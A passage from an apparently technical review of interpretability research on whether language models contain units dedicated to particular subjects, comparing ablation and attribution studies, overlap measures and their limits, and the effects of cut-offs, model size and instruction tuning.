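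These experiments show that the model needs the removed units for the matching task, but not whether it needs them for other subjects, because Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the removed units. The top 10% of units for mathematics include some that other groups also use, and removing them might harm performance on medicine nearly as much. The experiments therefore lack evidence of selectivity, which the definition of a dedicated unit used here also requires.

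For each group, the 10% of experts with the most selected units held 42% to 74% of that group's selected units, though most of these experts also held units for other groups. This may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject.

### Biology and chemistry as separate subjects

None of the studies above tested biology and chemistry separately. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) came closer in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, using an older model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 552 high-school exam questions on biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography, and 600 questions in six languages that asked for facts such as a person's birthplace.

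For each question, they used gradients to find the units that contributed most to the correct answer. They gave less weight to units that also mattered for many other questions, and discarded units that responded to option letters or common words such as "the". Then they strengthened or suppressed the remaining units and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They divided that change by the change on random questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the units are no more important for their own question than for an unrelated one.

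| What Chen and colleagues did to the units | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened them | 4.4 | 41.2 |
| Suppressed them | 5.6 | 36.0 |

The effects were six to nine times as selective for languages as for subjects, a contrast similar to the one Armstrong and colleagues found. The ratios for subjects are still well above 1, which suggests some specialisation. Part of it comes from the way Chen and colleagues selected units, because they tried to discard those that many questions share. With the common units left in, the ratios for subjects fell to 2.8 and 1.8. The units are also specific to single questions, so they could hold individual facts rather than a whole subject. A single ratio for all six subjects does not show whether biology's units matter more for chemistry than for geography.

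### Related subjects and shared units

Related subjects seem to share more units, although the evidence on school subjects is thin. In the study of exam questions, Armstrong and colleagues compared the top 2% of units for each pair of groups. The biomedical and elementary science sets had a Jaccard overlap of 1.2% to 1.6% in the three models, while no other pair exceeded 0.2%. They attribute the difference to the biology in both sets of questions.

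For comparison, two random sets of 2% would overlap by about 1.0%, so the biomedical and elementary science sets overlap only slightly more than chance, and all the other pairs overlap far less. The measure makes low overlap almost inevitable, because a unit's four shares sum to 100%. A high share for one subject leaves less for the others, just as a page with a single topic label cannot count towards a second topic. The near-zero overlaps that Armstrong and colleagues found for languages have the same problem. Their ablation results are much better evidence that languages have separate units.

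Code and mathematics are a stronger example of subjects that share units. Armstrong and colleagues found that removing the code units damaged performance on mathematics. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic shared more units with code than with physical reasoning. Code and mathematics both involve symbols and step-by-step rules, so they may share units because they require similar computation, rather than because they appear in the same text.

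### Why the studies disagree

Armstrong and colleagues looked for units that respond almost exclusively to one subject, while Han, Zhou and their colleagues compared sets of important units. Two subjects can have quite different sets even if hardly any unit is exclusive to either. For instance, a unit that ranked in the top 6% for medicine and the top 20% for mathematics would count towards a difference between the sets, but it would not come close to a share of 60%.

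The results also depend on the cut-off used to select units. Han and colleagues found that overlap within a kind of task was 5.4 times the overlap between kinds when they kept the top 0.05% of units, but only 1.4 times when they kept the top 5%. When they ablated units in one model, the damage to the same kind of task was 12.9 times the damage to other kinds at the stricter cut-off and 2.6 times at the looser one. The ratio of 2.4 that Armstrong and colleagues found for school subjects, after removing 2% of units, is therefore what one might expect if a small core of specialised units sits among many general ones. However, such a core should still have shown up in their count of units above 60% if its units were mostly inactive on other subjects.

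A unit can be equally active on all subjects but affect the answer in only one, because later layers use its value differently depending on context. Attribution would identify that unit as important for that subject, but its average activity would show no preference. In other cases, a unit responds to a subject but the model does not rely on it. Researchers looking for dedicated units should use attribution to choose candidates, then remove them and test the model on every subject.

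Breadth is the most important difference for the question of virology and biology. Languages, code, and abilities such as grammar and arithmetic separate best, and they differ in their tokens, the computation they need, or both. School subjects are all in English prose and often need the same kind of reasoning. None of these studies tested a narrow subject within a broad one, but the finding that biomedical questions share units with elementary science suggests that overlap would be greater there.

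Model size may also contribute. Han and colleagues tested models with at least 24 billion parameters, all of which could do the tasks, whereas Armstrong and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion. GPT-2 did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which shows that a model without an ability may also lack units for it. A larger model may have learned enough chemistry to need units for it, but none of these teams has tested school subjects across a wide range of model sizes.

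Armstrong, Han and their colleagues also studied models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, whereas the dependence between subjects in web text concerns pretraining. To measure how much later training changes which units matter, Zhou and colleagues ranked units by importance in successive saved versions of a model. In two model families, the rankings before and after the first stage of tuning had correlations of 0.97 and 0.85, and later stages barely changed the rankings. The units that matter in a finished model are therefore largely those that mattered at the end of pretraining. The rankings changed a great deal during pretraining, and in one family those from the first and last saved pretraining versions correlated at only 0.34.

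### Overlap compared with co-occurrence

Armstrong, Han, Zhou and their colleagues did not count how often subjects co-occur in the text on which their models trained, so their overlap figures cannot be compared with a phi or NPMI for the same pairs. The next step is to measure how often each pair of subjects shares a page or passage in the training text and test whether that predicts how many units the pair shares.

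Han and colleagues came nearest to testing whether word co-occurrence explains why tasks share units, when they checked how similar their prompts were. One of their measures used GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words tend to occur near each other in Wikipedia and news text. When they grouped the 46 tasks by the GloVe vectors of their prompts, the groups matched the four kinds of ability with a score of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping the tasks by shared units scored 0.78. Tasks of the same kind also shared more units than their GloVe similarity would predict, so word co-occurrence explains only part of the overlap.

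This still doesn't test whether subjects co-occur. The vectors describe the words in the prompts, and two subjects can use similar words without ever appearing on the same page.
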